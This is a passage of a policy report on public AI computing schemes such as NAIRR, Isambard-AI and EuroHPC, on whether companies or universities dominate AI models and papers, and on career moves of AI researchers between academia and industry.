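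Khandelwal and colleagues also tested how much such researchers could do. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, had trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. The same training was possible on four GPUs in 18 days, because better settings and newer chips cut the total from 192 GPU-days to 72. Academics can therefore train small models from scratch if they can wait, but a project that needs twenty such runs would take a four-GPU group about a year.

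Universities also differ greatly. Median research spending at American computing departments that award doctorates rose by about 50 percent from 2020 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation. In the latest year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the bottom quarter barely changed. A few departments may therefore be able to buy respectable computing clusters while most fall further behind.

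### How shared public computing works

Governments try to narrow these gaps with shared computing. The American scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, published by the NAIRR Task Force in January 2023, set out a design and estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data, software and training. Agencies would make a new $750 million investment every two years because chips age quickly. A separate organisation would run the service for $55 million to $65 million a year.

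NSF and its partners began with a pilot in January 2024 that relied heavily on donated technology and services. Microsoft promised $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, along with access to models, in *Broadening AI innovation* (2024). NVIDIA pledged $30 million in technology over two years. The government also supplied computers, including Summit.

Some donors to the NAIRR pilot limited their gifts to particular subjects. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* reported that OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects. Anthropic offered ten climate change researchers access to its Claude model. These gifts were small compared with Microsoft's and Nvidia's, so they can have shaped only a little of the pilot's research. A larger scheme funded in the same way would give donors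 more influence over which questions researchers had the resources to study.

The value of a gift in kind also depends on the donor's prices. For example, $20 million in credits would buy eight million GPU-hours at $2.50 each, but only two million at $10. A programme should therefore record the hours it receives as well as their stated value.

NSF listed 25 private and non-profit partners at the pilot's launch, including the chip makers Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Intel, and non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI. If one partner withdrew, some users could switch to another, though moving a project to a different kind of chip can take a lot of work.

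Allen and Taufer report that about 900 research teams and educators had used the pilot after two and a half years. Divided equally among them, the Microsoft and Nvidia pledges would come to about $55,000 per recipient, which is enough for many student projects but far too little to train a large model. An open application process also doesn't guarantee wide use. On earlier national computing resources, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 percent of users from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time.

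In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it in partnership with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*. The centre will run a national portal, train users and coordinate the suppliers. NSF described it as the operational foundation for a long-term resource.

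NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals, ruled out using the award to buy or run the hardware that researchers use, or to hold competitions for choosing suppliers. The task force had also wanted the operator to leave most machines to other providers, but its plan included $2.25 billion to pay them. The new centre has $7 million a year for coordination, about an eighth of what the task force thought the job would need.

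A public machine may fill part of the gap. The Texas centre also leads NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, for which the administration requested $81.5 million for construction in fiscal 2027. Its director, Dan Stanzione, told UC San Diego that the facility would provide computing that NAIRR users need. NAIRR's independence will depend largely on how much of its computing comes from public machines like this one.

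Britain has put more of its effort into machines that public institutions run. Its AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the smaller Dawn at Cambridge. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. The European Union and its partner countries buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC. By October 2025, EuroHPC had selected 19 "AI factories", which combine computing with technical help for researchers, start-ups and small companies. In February 2025, the European Commission announced plans for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which governments and companies would fund together.

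Public ownership protects a programme from a cloud company that changes its prices or conditions, but the programme still depends on chip makers. A machine with private investors must also earn money from customers, so even a very large gigafactory could have limited computing time for public research.

### What two million GPU-hours can do

Suppose a government gives a research project two million GPU-hours, on chips that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice, training uses only part of a chip's capacity. Pilz and colleagues assume 40 percent. The total computing, in arithmetic operations or FLOP, is then:

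2,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a very large allocation by academic standards. A researcher with four GPUs would need 57 years to do the same amount of computing. Isambard-AI could do it in 15 days and Colossus, with 200,000 chips, in ten hours, if they ran nothing else.

Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for a frontier model. One exception is Meta, which reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. For later models, the size of the machines gives a rough range for the computing used. From 2019 to 2025, the leading company machine consistently had about ten times the performance needed for the largest known training runs. The table therefore shows a 90-day run on a tenth of a leading machine and on the whole machine.

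| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of the two million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, largest model (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 13 |
| A tenth of Colossus for 90 days | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 22 |
| All of Colossus for 90 days | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 216 |
| A tenth of the projected 2026 leader for 90 days | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 54 |
| All of the projected 2026 leader for 90 days | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 540 |

On this estimate, a frontier training run in 2026 needs 50 to 500 times the allocation. The range is wide because the size of the machine is a projection and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it a run uses. The figures also leave out the experiments before the final run. Newer methods that calculate with less precise numbers can get more operations from the same chips, but companies benefit from them too.

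The gap is smaller if a country gives one project an entire machine. Running Isambard-AI for a year at 40 percent use would yield about 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train the largest Llama 3.1 model almost twice. No other project could use the machine that year, and the resulting model would match the scale of one from 2024.

### Which research needs that scale

Falling costs are the main reason to doubt that public research needs frontier-sized machines. AI chip performance has improved about 1.38-fold a year, according to Pilz and colleagues, or fivefold over five years. At that rate, a group that replaces its chips without buying more could run today's experiment in a fifth of the time five years from now.

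But the leading machines have improved 2.5-fold a year, or nearly a hundredfold over five years, because companies also buy more chips. After five years, the same group would be about twenty times further behind the frontier. Whether this gap matters depends on the experiment. One that needs a fixed amount of computing gets cheaper every year, so public researchers will eventually be able to afford it, while one that must use the largest model of the day keeps getting more expensive.

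The second group includes research on how new abilities or faults appear during the training of the largest models, and tests of whether a new training method still works at that scale. Many methods help small models but stop helping as models grow. Researchers can often learn something by extrapolating from a series of smaller models, but this is least reliable when something changes abruptly with size.

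Most other AI research needs much less computing power. Theory needs little, and many safety tests only require running a finished model, although testing a closed model requires the company's permission. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, let researchers build on training runs they could not have afforded. For example, they can study the largest Llama 3.1 model without repeating the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train it.

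As a rule of thumb, training a model takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or piece of text. Training an existing open-weight model with eight billion parameters on another ten billion tokens would therefore take about 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 333 GPU-hours. A group with four suitable GPUs could finish in three and a half days. Two million GPU-hours would cover 6,000 such experiments, or four runs training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens.

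Open weights also make researchers less dependent on cloud credits and developer accounts, which companies can end, because researchers can keep using a model they have downloaded under its licence. They still depend on companies to release new models, and if open models fall behind closed ones, research on open models may not apply to the most capable systems.

The parameters also do not show how training produced them. A researcher who wants to know whether a fault came from a particular set of documents needs the training data, and must usually remove the documents and train the model again. Fully open models make this possible because they come with their data and code. For a model with eight billion parameters, the two million GPU-hours would be enough for the original run and three altered ones.

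## What publication and model counts show

Researchers usually judge who does most AI research by counting models or papers, and the result depends on which they count. Companies built about 92 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, while universities wrote about 68 percent of the AI papers of 2024. Companies also own most of the largest computers, but ownership doesn't establish who does most of the research.

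### How the counting works

In most of these studies, researchers choose a set of papers, often from a few leading conferences because computer scientists publish much of their best work there. They take each author's employer from a database or the paper itself and label it as a university, company, government body or non-profit. They then compare the groups by number of papers, citations or topics.

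Classifying researchers' employers takes a lot of work. For *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Yamauchi and Katsurai downloaded 20,549 papers from two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, because existing databases had omitted or garbled many of them. Software extracted the affiliations and matched them to a public register of research institutions. Three automatic methods classified the names that had no match, and four people spent about 35 hours checking the 1,842 on which the methods disagreed.

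The results depend even more on how a study treats papers with authors from both sectors. Yamauchi and Katsurai call a paper joint if it lists at least one company and one academic affiliation. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) separates papers with any company involvement from the rest. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assigns each paper to the first institution that its senior author lists. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) relies mainly on the funders named in the acknowledgements.

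The most widely used list of models comes from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI classifies a model as joint only if at least 30 percent of its authors come from each sector, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*.

Suppose ten people write a paper about a new model. Eight work at a university and two, including the senior author, work at a company. A government grant pays for the work. Each study would classify the paper differently.

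| Study | What decides | How the paper counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list | Share of authors from each sector | University |
| Hao and colleagues | The senior author's first affiliation | Company |
| Yamauchi and Katsurai | Any author from each sector | Joint |
| Klinger and colleagues | Any company involvement | Involves a company |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Acknowledged funding | Not company-funded |

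The studies also treat authors with two employers differently. If a professor who also works for a company writes a paper alone, it counts as a joint paper under Yamauchi and Katsurai's rule. Under Hao and colleagues' rule, the paper's classification depends on which employer the professor lists first.

### Who builds the models

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, which Eastwood summarised for MIT in *Study*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson made the first full case that companies dominate AI research. They found that companies built 96 percent of the largest models by 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010, measuring size by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. On 20 standard tests of AI performance, companies, alone or with a university, had the leading model 62 percent of the time before 2017 and 91 percent of the time from 2020.

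The newest counts are similar. Stanford HAI's index, which uses Epoch AI's list, includes 95 models from 2025. Companies built 87, a university built one, companies and universities built five together, and other organisations built two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42.

Epoch AI lists a model as notable if it improved on the state of the art, attracted many citations, had more than a million monthly users, was historically significant or cost more than $1 million to train. The user and cost criteria favour companies almost by definition. A university model could still qualify through citations, but these take years to build up. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats a warning from an earlier Stanford index that a count of zero academic models means only that Epoch AI has not identified any as notable.

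The totals also change as Epoch AI adds models. Stanford's 2026 chapter counts 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, but its web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35. This hardly affects the main result, because companies would still account for about 80 percent of models even if all 14 extra ones came from universities.

Universities find it even harder to enter a list based on computing alone. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* covers models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Reaching that threshold takes about 69,000 GPU-hours on the chips assumed in the earlier example of two million GPU-hours, or two years on a typical academic's four GPUs.

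### Who writes the papers

According to Stanford HAI's index, universities wrote 68.1 percent of the roughly 258,000 AI papers from 2024, government institutions 12.4 percent, and companies 11.5 percent. These shares exclude papers whose authors' sector is unknown. There could be many such papers, since missing affiliations also kept the index from assigning a country to 39 percent of papers.

Companies account for a larger share of papers at leading conferences. Ahmed and his co-authors found that 38 percent of papers at such conferences had a company co-author in 2020, up from 22 percent in 2000. Hao and colleagues studied papers on foundation models, which are large general models that others adapt to many tasks. They searched 34,828 papers accepted at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024, plus rejected and withdrawn papers from one of those conferences. Of the 6,517 papers they found on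 foundation models, 4,851 came from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies.

The average academic institution in that sample had 7.9 papers and the average company had 8.7, so universities led because there were more of them. Google and Microsoft each had more papers than any university.

| What the researchers counted | Company share |
|---|---|
| Largest models (2021) | 96% |
| Notable models (2025) | 92% |
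| Papers at leading conferences with a company co-author (2020) | 38% |
| Foundation-model papers, by senior author (2022–2024) | 22% |
| AI papers of all kinds (2024) | 11.5% |
| Papers at ten leading conferences that acknowledge company funding (2020) | 11% |

The two conference figures for 2020 differ more than threefold, although both describe company involvement. Some of the difference comes from the choice of conferences, but most of it probably comes from how involvement was measured. A company's own researchers usually have no grant to acknowledge, so a count of acknowledgements can miss papers that a company paid for entirely through salaries.

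Model counts and paper counts differ so much because most AI papers do not introduce a large new model. In Hao and colleagues' sample, only 13 percent of papers dealt with the initial training of a model, while 36 percent dealt with adapting a trained model and 49 percent with running one. Among accepted papers that reported their hardware, the median number of GPUs used was four.

Universities can write most of the papers while companies build nearly all the models, but the university research can depend on those models. Meta's open-weight Llama models appeared most often in these papers. Paper counts include this work in the universities' total but don't show that the universities depended on the company that released the model.

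### Are companies withdrawing from publication?

*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu et al., 2025) tracks papers about large language models at 77 conferences. Google ranked first or second among institutions by number of these papers every year from 2019 to 2023. By 2024, universities such as Tsinghua and Nanyang Technological University had overtaken the companies that led at first.

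A company could have published more every year and still lost its place, because the number of such papers rose from 503 in 2019 to 7,109 in 2024. Open-weight models let many new university groups study the subject.

Stanford HAI found 19 company papers among the 100 most cited AI publications of 2022, but only six among those of 2024. Growing secrecy would produce such a fall, but the index counts papers written jointly by companies and universities in a separate category. Google's name was on seven of the top 100 papers of 2024, more than the company total of six, so at least one must have had authors from outside industry. The ranking can also change as newer papers collect citations.

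Gnewuch and Ruas saw a smaller decline in company-funded papers, from 11 percent of the total in 2020 to 9 percent in 2022. They suggest that large companies may be publishing more through their own channels. The share of joint papers in Yamauchi and Katsurai's data also peaked around 2020 and then fell. The evidence is consistent with companies publishing somewhat less at conferences, which would match the economic prediction that companies disclose less as they profit more from their research. It cannot show whether they also do less basic research, because publication counts miss any research that companies keep secret.

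### Computing power and citations

Papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others, according to Klinger and colleagues, cited in *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). One explanation is that companies have more computing power. Hao and colleagues tested this by comparing the hardware reported in papers with the papers' citation counts.

The number of GPUs was only modestly linked to citations. Total processing speed, which also reflects chip quality, had a stronger link. But several papers from groups with little computing power also did very well, and university and company papers did not differ significantly in the hardware they reported.

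This evidence has a serious weakness, since only about 17 percent of the papers stated how many GPUs were used. Hao and colleagues therefore surveyed 229 authors. For the 140 papers where they could compare the survey answer with the published figure, 46 percent of authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for experiments they left out. Even complete reporting would not prove that computing power leads to citations, because famous groups tend to have both better machines and more readers.

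Rejected papers offer a better comparison, because they come from people who tried to publish in the same place. At ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences that releases them, rejected papers used somewhat less computing power on average than the accepted ones. But the two groups overlapped so much that computing power can explain little of the difference between acceptance and rejection.

Selection may also explain some of the companies' lead in citations. A company can publish its best results and withhold the rest, while university researchers need publications to get jobs and grants. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12 percent of company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of unfunded papers. They used the h5-index, which grows more slowly than the number of papers, so part of the gap may exist because the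 company-funded group is small.

### Have companies narrowed the topics?

If companies were taking over the agenda of public research, one might expect academics to study fewer topics, and ones closer to what companies study. Klinger and colleagues looked for this in papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review. They collected 1.84 million papers in all sciences up to August 2020 and picked out those on AI. An algorithm then formed 750 topics from words that tended to occur together, and the researchers removed the vague ones, leaving 557.

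They measured diversity in several ways. One measure, the Rao-Stirling index, takes every pair of topics, multiplies their shares of the field by the distance between them, and adds up the results:

D = Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two different topics, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is larger the less often they appear in the same papers. Each pair counts twice, so a field with two unrelated topics of equal size, at a distance of 1, has a diversity of 0.5. If one topic grows to 90 percent of the field, diversity falls to 0.18.

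Diversity can fall in this way even if nobody abandons the smaller topic. If the field grows from 1,000 papers to 10,000, the smaller topic still doubles, from 500 papers to 1,000. Klinger and colleagues also used Weitzman's measure, which depends only on how different the topics are, so it would not change in this example.

"A Narrowing of AI Research?" found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years, which is a weaker result than narrowing. Research involving companies tended to be less diverse than academic research and to concentrate on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. Company research gave less attention to other methods, to the social and ethical effects of AI, and to uses in fields such as health.

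Most of the boom in language models came after these data end. At the eight conferences Hao and colleagues studied, the share of accepted papers about foundation models rose from 2 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024. That is a large concentration on one technology, though papers about it can address very different questions.

Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied about 9,250 papers that came with public code. Universities and other public bodies wrote 79.5 percent of them alone, companies wrote 5.1 percent alone, and mixed teams wrote the rest. Academic papers were more varied than company papers, even when Houssard repeatedly compared random samples of equal size to correct for the larger number of academic papers. This supports the prediction from economic theory that academics explore more widely than company researchers, though companies choose what to publish,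 so their papers may not reflect the full range of their research.

The mixed teams resembled the companies, while purely academic work remained distinct. Mixed teams combined topics in more conventional ways than purely academic teams did and were less likely to formally publish their papers. But they did better than either group working alone, with more citations than academic papers and about as much interest in their code as company projects attracted. Houssard concludes that academics who work with companies give up some of their own practices in return for resources and success.

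Yamauchi and Katsurai reached a different result. Academics led most of the 1,919 joint papers in their data, judging by the first author, and the content of joint papers did not differ significantly from that of other papers. The choice of conferences may have affected these results. Microsoft's Asian laboratory and Alibaba each took part in more than 500 joint papers, while Google, which leads many other counts, took part in only 57. The text comparison may also have missed modest differences in topic.

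### Influence or a shared response

Academics and companies may both have turned to deep learning because it worked better than the alternatives, so the similarity of their topics does not prove that companies influenced academics. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) provide some support for this view in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*. They extracted the names of methods, datasets and tools from papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022, and measured how much academic and company papers had in common. The two groups of papers grew more similar over time, especially after major changes in technology, and academic and company researchers drew on each other's work.

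If researchers were all responding to better methods, their work would have converged with this timing. If they were responding to pressure from funders, the convergence would more likely have followed the growth of company money. But some of the new methods came from companies. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. An academic who adopted it may have been following the evidence, but a company had chosen which design to develop.

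Houssard found that mixed teams of academics and company researchers reacted to new methods more like companies than purely academic teams did. This suggests that academics' reactions depend on more than a method's quality. Working with a company may have influenced them, but mixed teams may also have had better hardware, which would let them use methods that others could not run. Companies may also have looked for academics who already shared their interests. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same academics before and after they began to work with a company.

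Companies can also influence academics who have no ties to them by setting the tests used to judge progress. In Eastwood's summary, Ahmed argues that if company benchmarks prevail, young researchers will follow industry instead of "thinking about things differently". DARPA's annual speech recognition tests show that a public funder can have the same power. The present counts show who scores highest on a test, but rarely who designed it or why others adopted it.

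A shared response probably explains much of the general move to deep learning, but joint projects may also draw research towards company topics. Nobody has measured the size of that effect.

None of these studies records who chose the research question. The first author of an AI paper has usually done most of the work, but may be a student working on a supervisor's idea or an intern on a company's project. Funding statements are slightly better evidence of who chose the question. In Hao and colleagues' data, 85 percent of the papers that named a type of funder had government money and 29 percent had company money, with some having both. But only about 15 percent of papers did so, and readers cannot tell from a grant whether the researchers changed their plans to suit a company that lent them chips.

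Grant applications could help fill this gap because they state what researchers wanted to study before the work began. If researchers with company partners departed from their original questions more often than similar researchers without such partners, that would be much better evidence of lost direction than a count of names on papers.

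## What career data show about who leaves and who returns

Most people who move from universities to companies do so when they finish a doctorate. Far fewer established professors leave. Gofman and Jin, whose findings appear in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), counted 221 at North American universities who took industry jobs from 2004 to 2018, or about 15 a year. Public programmes therefore lose far more people at the recruitment stage than after hiring them, although losing one senior researcher can do more damage.

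### How researchers follow careers

The easiest way to track researchers' moves is to compare the affiliations they list on their papers. If someone lists a university in 2015 and Google in 2017, the analyst records a move in between. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) used this method. It cannot track people who stop publishing, as many do after joining a company, and it works poorly for people with two employers.

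Two surveys record the first jobs of new doctoral graduates but do not follow them any further. One is the Computing Research Association's annual survey of American and Canadian computing departments, whose latest edition is the *Taulbee Survey 2025*. The other is a federal survey of the graduates themselves. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), about 73 percent of American departments respond to the first on average, while more than 90 percent of graduates respond to the second. But the federal job figures from NCSES, NSF's statistics centre, make industry's share look larger because they leave out postdocs, the temporary research posts in which many academic careers begin.

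In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched authors from 89 computer science conferences with their profiles on a professional networking site, which cover whole careers. They began with almost 900,000 names and ended with about 150,000 people who listed both a degree and a job. People write their own profiles, and the study excludes anyone without a usable one.

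*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links publications to payroll records held by the US Census Bureau. It follows the jobs and earnings of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, including those who stopped publishing. This is the best of the four sources, but it counts every employer outside higher education as industry, so a researcher who left a university for a hospital or a non-profit institute appears to have joined a company.

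### Where new doctorates go

In 2011, new AI PhDs were equally likely to enter academia and industry. By 2020, nearly 70 percent went to industry, according to Stanford HAI. Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* notes that response rates to the survey behind this series have ranged from 61 to 83 percent, so small year-to-year changes mean little. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) put the share at 70 percent for 2023, which suggests the share has levelled off.

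The newest survey figures cover all of computing. At the 63 departments that reported every year, 61.4 percent of new American PhDs with known jobs went into industry in 2025, hardly more than in 2020.

| Group | Earlier share in industry | Later share in industry |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs, US and Canada | About equal with academia (2011) | Nearly 70% (2020) |
| New computing PhDs, US | 60.4% (2020) | 61.4% (2025) |
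| Computer science PhDs who published, worldwide, three years after graduating | 39% (2005 graduates) | 53% (2020 graduates) |
| All AI researchers working in the US | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) |

The same 63 departments awarded about 50 percent more computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2020. Since the share of graduates going to industry held steady, the number who went elsewhere probably rose by nearly half. That growth may not last, because the Computing Research Association also found that the number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15 percent in 2025.

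Among the PhDs whom Miserocchi and colleagues followed, 26 percent of 2005 graduates were on the tenure track three years later, compared with 15 percent of 2020 graduates. Over the same period, the share working at six large technology companies rose from 5 to 11 percent. The shift was slightly sharper among graduates of the top 50 departments, so companies were not simply hiring people whom universities did not want.

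### Who moves, and the "100 times" figure

Jurowetzki and colleagues found a growing net flow of researchers from universities to companies, especially from elite universities to firms such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Researchers were more likely to move if they worked on deep learning or were highly cited. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (*AI & Society*, 2025), Jurowetzki, Hain and two new co-authors found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave.

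Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* reports the later study's best-known finding, that researchers about five years into their careers whose work is among the most cited are 100 times more likely to leave than ten-year veterans with an average number of citations. The ratio compares each group's chance of moving to industry in the following year, as estimated by a model based on nearly seven million papers.

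The two groups differ in both age and citations, so neither difference alone accounts for the ratio. The ratio also doesn't measure how many people leave. If a veteran had a 0.05 percent chance of moving in a given year, a young star would have a 5 percent chance, and 95 out of 100 would still be at a university a year later. In the payroll data, age alone makes a much smaller difference. In 2021, 6.6 percent of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to industry, about twice the 3.4 percent rate for all ages. Some of those who moved were doctoral students who had finished their degrees.

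Highly cited researchers might leave more often because companies want them, or because people who want company jobs choose popular topics. Miserocchi and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using ICLR, a conference that publishes its referees' scores and rejected papers. They studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to it between 2017 and 2020, and weighted the rejected authors to match the accepted ones on referees' scores, age, education and job history.

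Among authors not already at one of the six companies, having a conference paper accepted raised the chance of moving to one by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in each of the next two years. Decisions on borderline papers depend partly on which editor handles them, so this is good evidence that companies recruit people because of their conference papers. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Among students, acceptance made men more likely to join one of the companies and women more likely to get a tenure-track job.

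The six companies are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, so the study misses some moves to the labs that matter most for frontier research.

### What happens to their work

Researchers publish much less after they join a company. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from a university to industry with people of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. This is fairer than a comparison with people who stayed, because everyone in it was willing to change jobs. Three years later, relative to the comparison group, those in industry were publishing 64 percent fewer papers and obtaining more than six times as many patents. The share who patented anything rose by only 6 percentage points, so a small group probably accounts for much of the increase in patents.

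Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar decline when they compared people who joined the six companies with people who took tenure-track jobs. After five years, the company group published 46 percent fewer AI papers and 65 percent fewer papers in other areas of computer science. They estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year. The loss may be smaller, because those who joined companies had published unusually often just before they moved, perhaps to get hired. It could be larger if their output would otherwise have kept growing.

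Findings on research quality are less consistent. Jurowetzki and colleagues' 2021 study found that researchers' citation impact rose after they moved to industry and then faded, and the 2025 study found that both novelty and impact declined. But Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies produced more highly cited AI papers than before, and fewer highly cited papers on other subjects. Selective publication by companies could explain part of the difference, and the studies also used different comparison groups.

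### Pay, computing power and other causes

A company's job offer usually combines higher pay with more computing power and better data, so a record of who accepted it cannot show which of these mattered. After 2017, the share of academic AI researchers under 40 who moved each year to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the share moving to other employers stayed at 2.6 percent. Akcigit and colleagues connect the rise with the transformer, which worked better the more data and computing power it had. But the large firms that could supply both could also pay the most, so the timing doesn't show which of these drew researchers either.

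Industry pays top AI researchers far more than academia does. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the best-paid 1 percent in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021. In academia it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Meta has since reportedly offered one researcher, a start-up founder, $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security. That is $62.5 million a year, more than twice what the Trump administration requested for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in fiscal 2027.

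In more ordinary jobs, the average American computer science professor earns $113,000 a year, while AI research scientists at companies such as Meta earn $335,000 including bonuses and shares, according to Stanford HAI.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Company pay | $335,000 |
| Average professor's pay | $113,000 |
| Difference | $222,000 |
| Company pay less 20 percent, for someone who values freedom to publish that highly | $268,000 |
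| Difference that remains | $155,000 |

On these figures, freedom to publish would make up for less than a third of the difference in pay. To prefer the university, a researcher would also have to value the university job's other advantages at about 46 percent of the company's pay.

This comparison overstates what a typical researcher gains by moving, because Meta pays better than most employers. In the payroll data, AI researchers who moved to industry earned 63 percent more than those who moved between universities. That premium would raise a salary of $113,000 to about $184,000, which some public programmes could match. The estimate covers moves from 2004 to 2018, and the premium may well have grown since.

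A funder could also spend the $222,000 on computing, which would pay for ten GPUs running all year at $2.50 per GPU-hour. According to Stanford HAI, academics who have any GPUs typically have between one and eight. It is not known whether this would keep more people than a raise. Deep learning researchers leave more often than others, which could be because they need more computing power or because companies want them more. Researchers could test the effect by comparing departments that bought large computing clusters with similar departments that did not.

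Some researchers leave even though they publish far less afterwards, so the freedom to publish evidently isn't enough to keep everyone. But those who value publishing most may be the ones who stay, so the choices of those who leave cannot show how much researchers in general value that freedom.

American universities can sponsor skilled workers for H-1B visas outside the annual cap that applies to companies, which should help them keep foreign researchers. Even so, the foreign-born share of AI researchers in industry rose from 49 percent in 2001–2010 to 55 percent in 2011–2021. This exemption may have slowed the increase, but the data cannot show by how much.

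Federal agencies are less able to hire researchers than universities are, because most civil service jobs are open only to American citizens. In the Computing Research Association's 2025 figures, 64 percent of new computer science doctoral students were nonresidents. A government laboratory that follows ordinary civil service rules therefore cannot hire most of the graduates that companies and universities compete for. It could instead fund a university or non-profit institute that can hire them.

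### Dual appointments

A professor can work for a company without resigning. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google's cloud business. Yann LeCun went part-time at New York University to become the first director of Meta's AI research laboratory. Other professors stay full-time and consult, often under university rules that allow about a day a week of outside work.

The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021, while it did not change among scientists overall. Second jobs in industry provided 7.6 percent of AI researchers' earnings in the later period, up from 6.3 percent. Akcigit and colleagues consider these figures too low, because the payroll records omit consultants paid as contractors.

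The same records can also make a dual appointment look like a departure, because the study assigns each person to their highest-paying job. Suppose a professor splits the week between a university and Meta, and each pays the average salary given above in proportion to the time worked. Once the professor spends just over 25 percent of the week at Meta, Meta pays more than the university, and the study counts the professor as working in industry. An analyst who relied on papers might still count the same person as an academic.

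These arrangements let universities keep a teacher and supervisor who might otherwise leave altogether, and use the part of the salary they save to fund a junior post. Students learn about methods that companies have not published, and may get access to company data or machines. Miserocchi and colleagues cite evidence that professors who collaborate with industry can continue to produce high-quality research.

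Conflicts arise because both jobs usually concern the same subject. If a professor has an idea that is useful to both employers, each may claim it, and a federal grant gives the government rights as well. A supervisor may also steer students towards questions that help the company, or hold back a student's paper while the company decides whether to seek a patent. Students can't easily object because they depend on the supervisor for references and often for their next job. A professor who advises the government on AI may also own shares in a company the advice affects.

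Universities commonly respond by requiring professors to disclose outside work and limiting the hours they spend on it. Disclosure helps a funder or a journal judge possible bias, but it doesn't protect the research agenda. A second supervisor with no ties to the company would give students more protection.

For a public programme, how many days a professor spends at a company matters less than whether the professor's group can choose its own research questions and run its experiments without the company's computers.

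### Moves back to universities and public bodies

About 70 percent of the AI researchers who left American universities were still in industry five years later. Up to 30 percent may have returned, though some could have dropped out of the payroll records for other reasons, such as moving abroad. In the profile data, company researchers who had published a paper were more likely than others to move to academia the next year, either because researchers who keep publishing find it easier to return or because they are more interested in doing so.

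The latest payroll figures suggest that 32 percent of AI researchers work in academia and that 3.4 percent of those leave each year. At those rates, universities would replace the researchers they lose if just 1.6 percent of researchers in industry moved to academia each year. New graduates would still tilt the balance towards industry, because most of them start there.

None of these studies counts moves from companies into government. The doctoral surveys don't follow people past their first job, and the payroll study counts every employer outside higher education as industry. Some former company researchers have joined government institutes. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became a research leader at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at its American counterpart in 2024. Beth Barnes,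 another former OpenAI researcher, founded METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The Allen Institute for AI, also a non-profit, has lost people to companies.

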